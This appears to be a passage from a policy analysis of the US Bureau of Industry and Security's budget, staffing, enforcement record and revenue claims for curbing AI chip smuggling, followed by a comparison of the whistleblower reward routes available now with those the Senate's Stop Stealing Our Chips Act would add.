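These add up to 465 new posts. Kessler also told Congress that the enforcement office would grow from 299 posts to 669, an increase of 370. If the Bureau were hiring 1,077 people, mostly for enforcement, that increase should be larger. The cost per post also fits 465. The 2026 request came to about $457,000 per new post. The 2027 request of $215 million comes to about $462,000 each for 465 posts, but only $200,000 each for 1,077. So 1,077 is the size the whole Bureau would reach, and subtracting the 465 new posts gives a present size of about 612.

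| Fiscal year | Funding | Funded posts | Posts in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $94 million | 403 | 171 |
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 | 473 |
| 2026, granted | $235 million | About 612 (inferred) | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 | 669 |

Congress has not yet funded the 2027 request. A House bill would provide the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, 2026). The committee approved it 32 to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill on November 12. That bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026).

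The government is running on a stopgap law that lasts until December 11, 2026, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Such a law generally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), drafted on December 8, would extend it to March 19, 2027. The amendment contains full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department.

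A large increase looks likely, because the Senate committee's figure is 76 percent above present funding. Last year the committee proposed much less than the House, and the final amount was closer to the committee's figure. But if the extension passes, nearly half of the fiscal year will be over before the Bureau can count on the money.

### Agents, analysts, officers abroad and licensing staff

The Bureau has asked for far more agents than other kinds of employees. In this table, the 2026 figures come from the Bureau and the 2027 figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

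| Staff | Posts before the requests | Extra posts requested for 2026 | Extra posts requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special agents | About 150 | 193 | 290 |
| Export control officers | 12 | 18 | 40 |
| Analysts and other enforcement staff | About 85 | 15 | 57 |
| Export Administration | 218 | 19 | 78 |
| Management and the supply-chain office | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 85 is the 247 enforcement posts minus the agents and officers. It includes managers, support staff and the people who enforce a law against joining foreign boycotts of Israel, so fewer than 85 are analysts. Kessler's total for the enforcement office rises by only 370, so 17 of the 57 posts for leads and prosecutions must be outside that office, perhaps among the Bureau's lawyers.

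The agents work from headquarters, nine field offices, three smaller offices, and desks at other agencies' offices in 18 more cities. That averages about five agents per city. An undercover operation like the one in New Jersey could easily occupy every agent in an office.

Enforcement agents depend on Export Administration. To bring a case, they need an expert there to determine that the item required a license, and the same expert may have to testify at trial. In 2025, 33 engineers and other technical staff did this work for roughly 150 investigators. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers, making 71 experts for at least 440 agents, so each expert would support about six agents instead of five.

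The same office also runs Section 232 tariff investigations. The Bureau has launched more than a dozen under the current administration, on goods including lumber, pharmaceuticals and trucks. The 40 extra people for this work would fill more than half of the office's new posts and would not review chip licenses.

Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* described the 2027 request as "focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support". This is a strange balance after the November 2026 rule, because Export Administration has to handle all the new license applications for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

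### Departures since January 2025

The Bureau has fewer people than posts. Nobody outside the government has an official count of how many people have left. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for one in a July 2026 letter, and also asked how many of the vacated posts the Bureau had refilled or abolished (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The Bureau had shrunk by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis of federal personnel data, agency records and changes to LinkedIn profiles, described in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*. This is the best available figure, and it fits GAO's count well. GAO counted 533 people in post at the end of fiscal 2024, and a loss of 101 would be 19 percent of them, leaving about 430.

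Bloomberg separately found turnover of nearly 20 percent among the staff who write rules and process licenses. Turnover counts people who leave even if the agency replaces them, so the number of staff may have shrunk by less than that. The 20 percent figure in Warren's letter is the share of staff lost by the entire Commerce Department, which also runs the census and the weather service, so it is weak evidence of the Bureau's own losses.

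If about 430 people now fill about 612 posts, nearly a third of the posts are empty. This is a rough estimate. Some of the 612 posts are new, and the Bureau had little time to fill them before Bloomberg's April 2026 story. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) called the Bureau a "500-person agency" that January, though that may be a round number. Even with 500 people, more than a hundred posts would be vacant, twice as many as in 2024.

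It is unclear how many of the missing people were agents. Those who left in early 2025 included senior engineers, division directors and leading experts on the export regulations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). Lawyers told the newsletter that investigations had not necessarily slowed as a result. But they spoke only a few months into the administration, and a subpoena issued in May usually belongs to a case opened long before. Some former Commerce officials have since alleged failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

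Only 33 technical staff support all of the Bureau's criminal investigations, so losing three or four who understand chips would slow chip cases even if every agent stayed.

### Cases per agent

The Bureau of Industry and Security's main argument for more agents is their caseload. It told Congress that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases, while FBI and Homeland Security agents working on similar export cases typically had 6 to 10. Elsewhere in the same document, the average is 26 cases plus 19 leads. With either figure, an agent receiving a new tip would already have, on average, more than 40 cases and leads.

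Agencies may count cases differently, which weakens the comparison. If the Bureau's agents open a file for every suspicious shipment, and many of those files end with a phone call or a warning letter, 23 cases might be less work than ten large FBI investigations. The Bureau also had a strong incentive to choose a striking number for a budget request. Still, Kessler repeated in July 2026 that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and no one seems to have argued the opposite.

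The Bureau said that 193 more agents would bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, dividing those 3,450 cases among 343 agents gives about ten each, the top of that range. If they have 26 each, the result is a little over eleven, which is above the range. The 290 agents in the 2027 request would bring the average to about eight.

All of this assumes that no new cases arrive. At 19 leads per agent, 2,850 leads are waiting for attention, and the point of hiring agents is to investigate more of them. If half of those leads became cases, 440 agents would be back to eleven cases each. Whistleblower rewards would bring in still more leads. The caseload might therefore stay high for years after a hiring surge, which wouldn't mean the surge had failed.

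Kessler's budget request would slightly more than double the enforcement office, but he said that the office "should be orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that would mean at least 29,900 people, nearly as many as the whole FBI has.

### Coverage abroad

In mid-2025 the Bureau had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. It completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in the previous fiscal year, down from 1,509 in 2023.

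If the officers did all the work, each would cover five countries and make 120 checks. In practice, special agents fly out from the United States to check places that no officer covers. Even so, an officer who makes two or three visits a week, and has to arrange each one with the host government, travel there and write a report, has little time to inspect the goods. Inspectors need time on site to expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

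The officers' locations also matched the smuggling routes poorly. Most known cases ran through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but only Singapore had a resident officer.

Coverage may have improved since then. Kessler testified that the 2027 budget would raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65, and the 40 extra export control officers account for the difference. The Bureau had apparently doubled its overseas posts to 25 in a year, although he did not say whether all 25 people had arrived. If 65 officers shared the same total number of checks, each would have about 22 a year. If the Malaysian government agreed, an officer in Kuala Lumpur could then return to a suspicious data center several times, or after the owner thought the inspection was over.

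### License processing times

Licensing has slowed sharply. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Warren's letter. The Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the decline at about 25 percent, presumably measured against a different period.

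The average may understate the delays. The regulations require the Bureau to settle an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, and the 62-day average is well within that limit. But Warren cites reports that the Bureau has held some routine applications indefinitely. If the average includes only applications that have received an answer, it leaves out the ones that have been waiting longest.

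Lost staff are one of several causes of the licensing delays. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions the long government shutdown as well as turnover. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to a lack of policy direction and a growing number of other tasks, such as vetting Nvidia's sales to China and the Middle East. Kessler was also insisting on personally reviewing nearly every application, according to Tom's Hardware. Hiring more licensing officers would do little to reduce the delay from his reviews, since nearly all the applications they processed would still go to him.

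Additions to the Entity List show even more clearly that output is a poor measure of staffing. The Bureau added 465 parties in 2023. By late July 2026, according to Warren, it had added none since the previous October. Losing a fifth of the staff can't explain a fall to zero, so someone must have decided to stop or delay the additions.

### Why hiring takes so long

If Congress provided the full $450 million, the enforcement office would have to add 370 posts and fill its current vacancies. By comparison, it added 76 posts in the eleven years to 2024.

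A new special agent needs a background investigation and a security clearance, which can take many months. Recruits who have never been federal investigators also spend about three months in basic training, and then have to learn export law, shipping documents and enough about the technology to tell one chip from another. An experienced colleague has to supervise them during this time, so hiring many recruits at once can initially reduce the number of cases an office handles.

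The Bureau could save time by recruiting agents from the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations, who already have the training and clearance. But some of those agents already work on chip smuggling, and moving them to the Bureau would add little to enforcement overall.

Pay is a particular problem for technical staff. Matthew Borman, a former senior Bureau official, said the Bureau struggles to hire and keep people partly because they can earn more in industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). An engineer who can assess an AI chip design could work for a chip company, and an expert on the regulations could advise exporters at a law firm. Borman also wanted more people who could combine data from different countries to trace what leaves a transit country and where it goes next. Banks and technology companies also want people with those skills.

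Posts abroad take longest to fill. The American ambassador has to approve each new position at an embassy, the host government has to admit the officer, and the officer's family has to be willing to move. The job also suits experienced investigators better than recruits. If the Bureau chose 40 new officers from its about 150 agents, it would lose more than a quarter of its investigators at home until it had trained replacements.

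The Bureau's plans left little room for such delays. In its 2026 request, it asked for 226 new enforcement posts and expected them to provide 176 years of work in the first year. To achieve that, the average recruit would have had to start less than three months into the fiscal year, which began with the shutdown.

Money that arrives late and changes from year to year makes this worse. An agent hired in 2027 needs a salary in 2028, so a manager who is unsure of next year's budget has reason to hire cautiously. The 2022 emergency money, for example, left temporary staff waiting for permanent posts to fall vacant.

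### The missing workforce plan

GAO found that the Bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed or what they should do. The Bureau last tried to make one in 2016, when it estimated how often its staff performed each task and how long the task took, and recommended staffing growth for fiscal 2018 to 2022. It stopped including the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not tell GAO what had happened to the plan because the employees who had worked on it had left.

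Since then the Bureau has decided each year what to ask for. Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from looking further ahead. In March 2024 they produced a workload assessment, which concluded that the Bureau needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. Officials said they had used a staffing model to get the numbers, but when GAO asked for the analysis, the material it received did not include the model. The Bureau had paid a contractor for a proper estimate of staffing needs only in its new supply-chain office.

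GAO recommended in June 2025 that the Commerce Department make a long-term workforce plan. The department agreed with this and with three other recommendations about sharing information and license conditions with other agencies. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

The Bureau may still need all the people it is asking for. An agency can be clearly short of staff without knowing exactly how short, and a plan from before the 2022 chip controls would be out of date anyway. But Congress has little basis for judging the mix of staff. The Bureau has cited the 6-to-10 caseload as its reason for wanting more agents and has given a ratio for the engineers who support them. It has not published a similar calculation for analysts, who would sort incoming tips before agents saw them. The 2027 request includes five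 new agents for every new post devoted to finding leads and prosecuting cases, and without GAO's plan it is hard to tell whether that is too many agents or too few analysts.

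## Whether more agents mean more enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants more agents because it expects them to produce more enforcement. Its annual figures provide only limited support for this, mainly because so much else changed at the same time.

### The Bureau's record

The table covers fiscal years. Its figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The later figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *FY 2023 Annual Report*, *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

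| Fiscal year | Convictions | Administrative actions | Civil penalties | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 | 31 | $32.9 million | 987 |
| 2021 | 50 | 57 | $9.8 million | 1,030 |
| 2022 | 58 | 69 | $1.9 million | 1,151 |
| 2023 | 67 | 147 | $303.4 million | 1,509 |
| 2024 | No figure | Nearly 70 | Over $6.5 million | Over 1,440 |
| 2025 | 65 | 53 | $108.1 million | 1,840 |

There is no matching yearly count of agents or of investigations opened. Two comparisons are still possible, but they support different conclusions.

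The first is between 2013 and 2023. The Bureau described its 58 convictions in 2022 as the most since 2013 and the second most since 2010, and its 67 in 2023 set a record. The 2013 total must therefore have been roughly 59 to 66. Convictions grew by at most 14 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the enforcement office's funded posts grew by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024.

The second is between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau had 150 agents in early 2024, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024), and about the same number in mid-2025. Staffing therefore can't explain why civil penalties rose more than sixteenfold from one fiscal year to the next, or why indictments rose from 112 to 162 between the two calendar years.

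End-use checks follow staffing more closely, since somebody has to make each visit. Export control officers made about 1,190 checks in 2023, when they worked from seven cities, and about 1,620 in 2025, when they worked from ten. Their share of all checks rose from 79 percent to 88 percent.

Of the 53 administrative actions in 2025, 29 barred people from exporting because a court had already convicted them of a crime. Another 13 were temporary bans, mostly renewals of bans on Russian airlines. Only 11 were settlements, ten of which included a fine. Actions peaked at 147 in 2023, but 102 of those were post-conviction bans, so that total is a poor measure of new investigations.

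The convictions are just as mixed. The 2025 report lists 63 of the 65 convictions, leaving out two that courts had sealed. By my count, 28 of the listed cases involved guns, gun parts or ammunition, and none involved smuggled AI chips.

Hsu's guilty plea in the Gatekeeper case came a few weeks after the fiscal year ended. If the Bureau assigned new agents the way it has assigned its current ones, many would work on gun cases.

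### Lags, rule changes and a few giant fines

Even a complete series of staff numbers would be hard to interpret, because penalties come years after the work that led to them. According to *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026), Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shipped machines illegally between March 2021 and June 2022. It settled in February 2026. An agent hired in 2025 can have contributed little to the resulting fine, and one hired in 2027 might not produce a similar fine until the 2030s.

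The Bureau also changed its penalty rules. In 2022 it raised penalties for the most serious violations and stopped letting companies settle without admitting what they had done. In 2023 it began to treat a deliberate failure to report a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty. Such choices can greatly change what a company pays. In November 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million worth of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a penalty of about 3 percent of the wafers' value. Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its shipments. The facts of the two cases differed, but no plausible change in staffing could produce a gap that wide.

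In China, where officials had been slow to schedule end-use checks, a rule change also did more than extra inspectors could have. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would restrict trade with Chinese companies it could not check, and would eventually add them to the Entity List if their government kept stalling. The Bureau credits this policy with clearing the whole backlog of checks in China.

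Managers can also redirect the agents they have. The share of cases involving a priority technology, use or user rose from 70 percent to more than 85 percent, according to an official quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

Finally, a few cases account for most of the money. Seagate's $300 million penalty for selling hard drives to Huawei made up 99 percent of the civil penalty total in 2023. In 2025, two cases produced 89 percent of all fines, forfeitures and restitution. One was against Cadence Design Systems, which supplies chip-design software. The other was against a helicopter company and John Walker, who was convicted of aircraft fraud and employing uncertified mechanics and had to forfeit $70 million.

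### What the 2025 and 2026 penalties were for

The Bureau imposed a $95 million civil penalty on Cadence for selling $45 million worth of design tools and technology to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and using an alias. Applied Materials settled for $252 million over ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon. The company sent them to South Korea for assembly and testing, then to SMIC, China's leading foundry, after wrongly concluding that the work in Korea took them outside American export law. Bosch agreed to $36 million in penalties over electronics and car software that reached a company on the Entity List, according to Kessler.

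Almost every case in early 2026 involved supplies to SMIC, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. The supplies included brushes used in chipmaking, sold by a California company with no export compliance procedures.

These cases matter for AI because SMIC and other Chinese foundries need foreign tools to make advanced chips. But they required a different kind of investigation than chip smuggling does. The companies traded under their own names, kept records, and had assets in the United States, and much of the dispute with Applied Materials was about what the law meant. Lawyers and engineers can do a lot of the work on such cases from an office, whereas in the Gatekeeper case an agent had to go undercover in a warehouse. Success against Applied Materials is therefore weak evidence that more agents would catch more smugglers.

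### Whether new agents would pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", as quoted by Sheppard Mullin. The 2027 request includes nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call. That is about $486,000 per position, or $524,000 per agent including the cost of support staff.

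The same money would also pay for the 40 extra export control officers. They are probably among the 290 agents, because the agents, 23 support staff and 57 analysts add up to exactly the 370 posts that Kessler said the enforcement office would gain. If they are, the total of 465 new posts from adding up the items in the request counts the officers twice, and the real total is 448.

To break even, the new staff would have to bring in an additional $152 million a year. The table compares this with the Applied Materials settlement and with a typical year's penalties. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* reports that annual civil and criminal export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion since fiscal 2011, with a median of $29 million.

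| Claim | Extra penalties needed per year | In cases the size of Applied Materials | In median years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cover their cost | $152 million | One every 20 months | 5 |
| Agents bring in 3 times their cost | $456 million | Nearly 2 a year | 16 |
| Agents bring in 10 times their cost | $1.52 billion | 6 a year | 52 |

Acting alone, the Bureau has imposed only one penalty larger than the one on Applied Materials, so six of that size a year would be extraordinary.

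The best evidence for Lutnick's claim comes from fiscal 2025. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, by the Bureau's head of enforcement (Peters 2026), compares the office's $87 million in funding with $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together these come to 3.2 times the funding, just inside Lutnick's range. But the government may collect less than the total, because restitution goes to victims and half of Cadence's civil penalty was suspended while it paid its criminal fine. Without the Cadence and helicopter cases, the total would be about $30 million, a third of the office's funding.

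A longer period is more representative. From 2020 to 2025, civil penalties, criminal fines and forfeitures came to about $650 million, or $108 million a year. With 150 agents, that is around $720,000 per agent a year, which would cover the cost of a new agent but is well short of three times that cost. Three cases (Seagate, Cadence and the helicopter company) accounted for 84 percent of the money. The rest came to about $110,000 per agent a year. Including the Applied Materials case would raise the average but make it depend even more on a few cases.

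The Bureau of Industry and Security makes a much bolder claim, that each agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year since 2012. With 150 agents, this would be about $500 million a year. Even with 100, it would be $330 million, more than the Bureau reported for any year from 2020 to 2025. Two settlements with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, for $1.19 billion in 2017 and $1 billion in 2018, explain part of the total, but spread over 13 years they add only about $170 million a year. The Bureau did not show its calculation, and it may be counting money that other agencies collected in joint cases.

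These figures are all averages, and the budget should be based on how much the *next* 290 agents would bring in. They might bring in less than the present ones, because the Bureau presumably already gives priority to its largest cases, and few companies sell enough to China to incur a $250 million fine. But agents with more than 20 cases each may be leaving some large ones untouched. The record isn't enough to tell whether new agents would bring in less, but I would not budget on the assumption that they will pay for themselves.

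If large cases take four years, the government would spend about $600 million on the new staff before it collected the first big fines.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of security

Few security agencies cover their own costs, and the Bureau doesn't need to. If 290 agents cost $152 million a year and kept tens of thousands of advanced chips out of China, supporters of the controls would probably consider the money well spent even if the agents brought in no revenue.

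Judging agents by revenue could steer them away from smugglers. A large American company that misread the rules can pay $252 million, but a reseller with a rented warehouse can't, and a shell company in Hong Kong may have no assets to seize. An office that had to justify its budget through fines would do better to audit equipment makers than to watch a warehouse in New Jersey. IAPS raises a related concern that letting the Bureau spend penalty money on enforcement generally could encourage it to pursue unjust penalties.

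Fines also come too late to undo the harm. SMIC received the last of the machines more than three and a half years before Applied Materials settled. And successful deterrence reduces revenue from fines, because companies that obey the law don't pay them. A fall in penalties could mean that the Bureau had become more effective or that it had stopped looking for violations.

Higher penalties would raise revenue without any new agents. Peters has asked Congress for them, noting that the separate law on weapons exports allows about $1.2 million per violation, roughly three times ECRA's fixed maximum. The difference hardly matters for AI chips, because ECRA also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value, which for a shipment of servers is usually far more than either amount. Sheppard Mullin reports that Peters also supports extending the time limit for bringing cases from five years to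 ten. That change could matter more, given how long these investigations take.

Better measures would include the number of chips seized before they left the country, the share of inspected data centers with missing servers, and the price of banned chips in China compared with elsewhere. More effective enforcement should widen that price gap, but a surge in Chinese demand would too.

### What studies of other agencies found

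No published study appears to have measured the effect of hiring export enforcement agents. The closest evidence comes from other agencies, where researchers could compare similar people, offices or cities that received different amounts of enforcement.

The best-known study of whether enforcement pays for itself, *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues, 2023), used internal records from the Internal Revenue Service to compare the cost of audits with the revenue they raised. An additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes returned more than $12, while a dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes returned about $5. Most of this revenue came from audited people paying more tax in later years. Based on taxpayers whom the agency had chosen at random, this later revenue was at least three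 times what the audit itself raised.

They also used a 40 percent fall in audits between the 2010 and 2014 tax years to estimate the returns to additional audits. The audits the agency gave up would have returned more than the average audit. This is the best evidence against assuming that an understaffed agency has already taken all the good cases.

The tax result applies best to companies like Cadence and Applied Materials, which will still be exporting next year and have strong reason to be more careful. It applies poorly to smugglers, because a front company can close and reopen under another name, while a taxpayer has to file again next year. Tax agencies also receive a return from nearly everyone they might audit, whereas the Bureau has no list of smugglers.

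Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, deals more directly with overloaded investigators. *Wearing Out the Watchdog*, by Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, found that SEC offices with heavier backlogs were less likely to open investigations and took longer to complete them. This supports the Bureau's argument that an agent with 23 cases fails to pursue good leads. But the backlogs were not random, and an office may be busy because its region has more fraud or more complicated companies.

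The cleanest evidence on hiring comes from the police. In 2009 the federal government expanded a grant program for hiring police officers from less than $20 million to $1 billion, and funded cities whose applications scored above a cutoff. *More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello 2019) compares cities above and below the cutoff. Police numbers rose by about 3.2 percent in the cities above it relative to the others, and crime, weighted by its cost to victims, fell by about 3.5 percent.

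Mello could measure crime itself because victims report robberies and stolen cars. Nobody reports smuggled servers in the same way, so in a similar study of the Bureau it would be hard to distinguish a fall in smuggling from smuggling that had become harder to detect. Police also deter crime by being visible on the street, while most export agents work out of sight. The study makes it more plausible that hiring agents would reduce smuggling, but it doesn't show by how much, and a 3.2 percent increase in police is far smaller than a tripling of the number of agents.

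The Bureau could produce better evidence itself. It will have to hire in stages anyway, so it could choose at random which of several equally busy field offices get new agents first, then compare how quickly the offices deal with leads. It could also select some end-use checks at random to estimate how often goods go missing.

### Agents compared with other uses of the money

Agents are the largest part of the 2027 request, but they may not be the best use of each additional dollar.

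The case for hiring engineers is unusually strong because every prosecution depends on their license determinations. In fiscal 2021 the Bureau made 960 of these for its own agents and 1,987 for the FBI and Homeland Security, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two-thirds of the work was therefore for investigators outside the Bureau's headcount. Kessler requested $11.7 million for 38 more specialists, or about $308,000 each, much less than an agent costs. If determinations are holding up cases, an engineer could speed up work at three agencies. The Bureau has not published how long investigators wait for determinations, which would be useful to know before it hires 290 agents who will need more of them.

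Export control officers have the clearest output. In 2025 each of the 12 officers made about 135 checks on average. A quarter of all checks led to further action, such as a license denial or a referral to investigators, in both 2022 and 2023, even though the number of checks rose by 31 percent. The additional checks were apparently no less useful than the earlier ones, which is the closest thing to evidence in the Bureau's record that more staff produce more results. However, some of those actions followed checks that a government had blocked, and a quick visit can fail to reveal that the servers in a warehouse are dummies.

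Officers could also stop more shipments before they leave. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 took place before the goods were sent. Exports of AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now often require a license, so an officer could visit the proposed data center while the application is pending and see whether it has the power and cooling for the servers.

Analysts are harder to assess, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't publish how many cases begin with their work. It did report that one program, which asks manufacturers to watch for suspicious orders, produced 37 leads in 2023, down from 85 the year before. Agents already have about 19 leads each waiting, so finding more would be less useful than sorting the leads that involve a $500 million customer from those that involve a single graphics card. An analyst who did that well could save several agents months of work.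 The need for sorting would also grow most if the government started paying for tips.

Better data systems could help with the same problem. In December 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that years of underfunding had left the Bureau's technology in "dreadful" condition, as Nextgov reported. A system that matched export filings with corporate records and foreign customs data could flag, for example, a three-month-old company in Malaysia buying $100 million worth of servers. Unlike new agents, software requires no security clearances or postings abroad, and it would make every analyst and agent more productive. But government technology projects often run late, and flags are useful only if staff have time to follow them up.

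The Bureau also needs more agents, since none of these other staff can make an arrest or go undercover. But the evidence favors hiring the engineers and overseas officers first, then adding agents and analysts together. An extra agent adds little if the case is waiting for an engineer, and neither can do much about a smuggler named in a lead that no analyst has read.

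## What a whistleblower can claim now and what the Senate bill would add

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not pay for tips. Someone who reports chip smuggling can earn money only if the smuggling also breaks a law enforced by another agency that has a reward program. Federal law offers four such routes, and chip smuggling fits none of them well.

### What one employee could claim today

Suppose Maya schedules shipments for an American server maker whose shares trade on Nasdaq. She discovers that $300 million of servers sold to a company in Malaysia are going on to Shenzhen, and that her manager knows. She reports this to the Bureau and hands over the shipping records. The Bureau could fine the company up to $600 million, twice the value of the sale, but settles for $200 million.

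Her most obvious option is the program run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department office that fights money laundering. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Congress created the program in 2020 for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks report suspicious payments. In 2022 Congress extended it to three laws that the government uses to impose sanctions, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), but not to ECRA, the law behind the chip controls.

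The Bureau has encouraged people to take export tips to FinCEN anyway, because smuggling often involves laundered money or a buyer under sanctions. But a tip can earn a reward only if the Treasury or the Justice Department brings the case. According to IAPS, a penalty from the Bureau alone does not count, so Maya would get nothing from the $200 million settlement.

She would do better if the company in Malaysia had been buying for someone on the Treasury's sanctions list. If the Treasury fined her employer $50 million for that, FinCEN would owe her $5 million to $15 million. FinCEN can also pay for related cases based on the same information, so she might get a share of the Bureau's fine too.

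The gap depends partly on which law the government's lawyers use. Before 2018 they brought some export cases under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the sanctions laws that FinCEN's program now covers. Today they would usually bring a case over a similar shipment under ECRA.

The Justice Department has a newer program for tips about corporate crime, a three-year pilot that began in August 2024. It pays whistleblowers from the money and property that convicted companies forfeit. After costs and compensation for victims are deducted, a whistleblower can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. The department decides whether to pay anything. In May 2025 it added sanctions offenses and trade and customs fraud to the crimes the pilot covers, but did not name export-control violations.

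Maya's lawyer could argue that false shipping papers amount to trade fraud. If prosecutors agreed and the company forfeited $50 million, she could receive up to $15 million. The Bureau's civil settlement would not count toward her award, because the company forfeits nothing in it.

The Senate bill's sponsors modeled their program on the SEC's. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. Smuggling is not a securities violation, so Maya would have to show that her employer misled investors, perhaps by assuring them that it obeyed export law when executives knew otherwise. A $40 million SEC penalty would bring her $4 million to $12 million. She could also claim a share of what the Justice Department collected in a criminal case based on the same information, but not a share of the Bureau's fine,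 because the SEC program doesn't cover the Bureau's cases.

Most people who know about chip smuggling could not use the SEC program. Hao Global, Earthmade and the Tampa group's realty company were small private businesses, with no public shareholders to mislead.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has cheated it out of money. The defendant pays up to three times the loss, plus penalties, and the person who sued receives 15 to 30 percent of the payment. But sending servers to China takes no money from the Treasury. Maya also can't argue that the company owed the government a fine, because appeals courts have generally held that a fine isn't a debt until an agency imposes it.

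Maya would have a case if the company had also cheated on import duties. If it had imported H200 chips and used false papers to avoid $20 million of the 25 percent tariff, it could owe $60 million, and her share would be $9 million to $18 million.

| What the government does | Program | What Maya could receive |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau fines the company $200 million and nobody else acts | None | $0 |
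| The Treasury also fines it $50 million over sanctions | FinCEN | $5 million to $15 million, perhaps plus a share of the Bureau's fine |
| A court convicts it and it forfeits $50 million | Justice Department pilot | Up to $15 million, if prosecutors treat the crime as trade fraud and choose to pay |
| The SEC fines it $40 million for misleading investors | SEC | $4 million to $12 million |
| It repays $20 million in evaded tariffs three times over | False Claims Act | $9 million to $18 million |

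Maya must decide whether to risk her job without knowing which of these outcomes will happen. In the simplest one, shown in the first row, she gets no money.

### Who could claim under the Senate bill

The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a reward program at the Bureau itself. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version on May 20, 2026. Maya's $200 million case could earn her between $20 million and $60 million under the bill.

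Any individual could claim, whether American or foreign, alone or together with others. A foreign clerk at a freight company in Johor or an engineer at a front company in Singapore would qualify on the same terms as Maya. This matters because so much of the evidence is abroad. A few people would be ineligible:

- federal employees who report something as part of their job
- people under Treasury sanctions
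- people on the Bureau's Denied Persons List, which bars them from exporting
- people on the Entity List

The last exclusion would not bar most Huawei employees from claiming, because the company is on the Entity List but they are not listed as individuals. Unlike the SEC's rules, the bill also does not exclude foreign officials, so a Malaysian customs officer who noticed a suspicious shipment at work could apparently ask for a reward.

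The bill has no general exclusion for criminals, although Warner's office said in *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025) that there would be exceptions for "known terrorists and criminals." The SEC can't pay anyone convicted of a crime connected to the case, but under the bill a convicted smuggler who was on none of the lists could ask the Bureau for an award. The Bureau's main ground for refusing would be a separate rule against rewarding information that someone obtained by committing a crime, and it is legally unclear whether a smuggler "obtained" information by smuggling.

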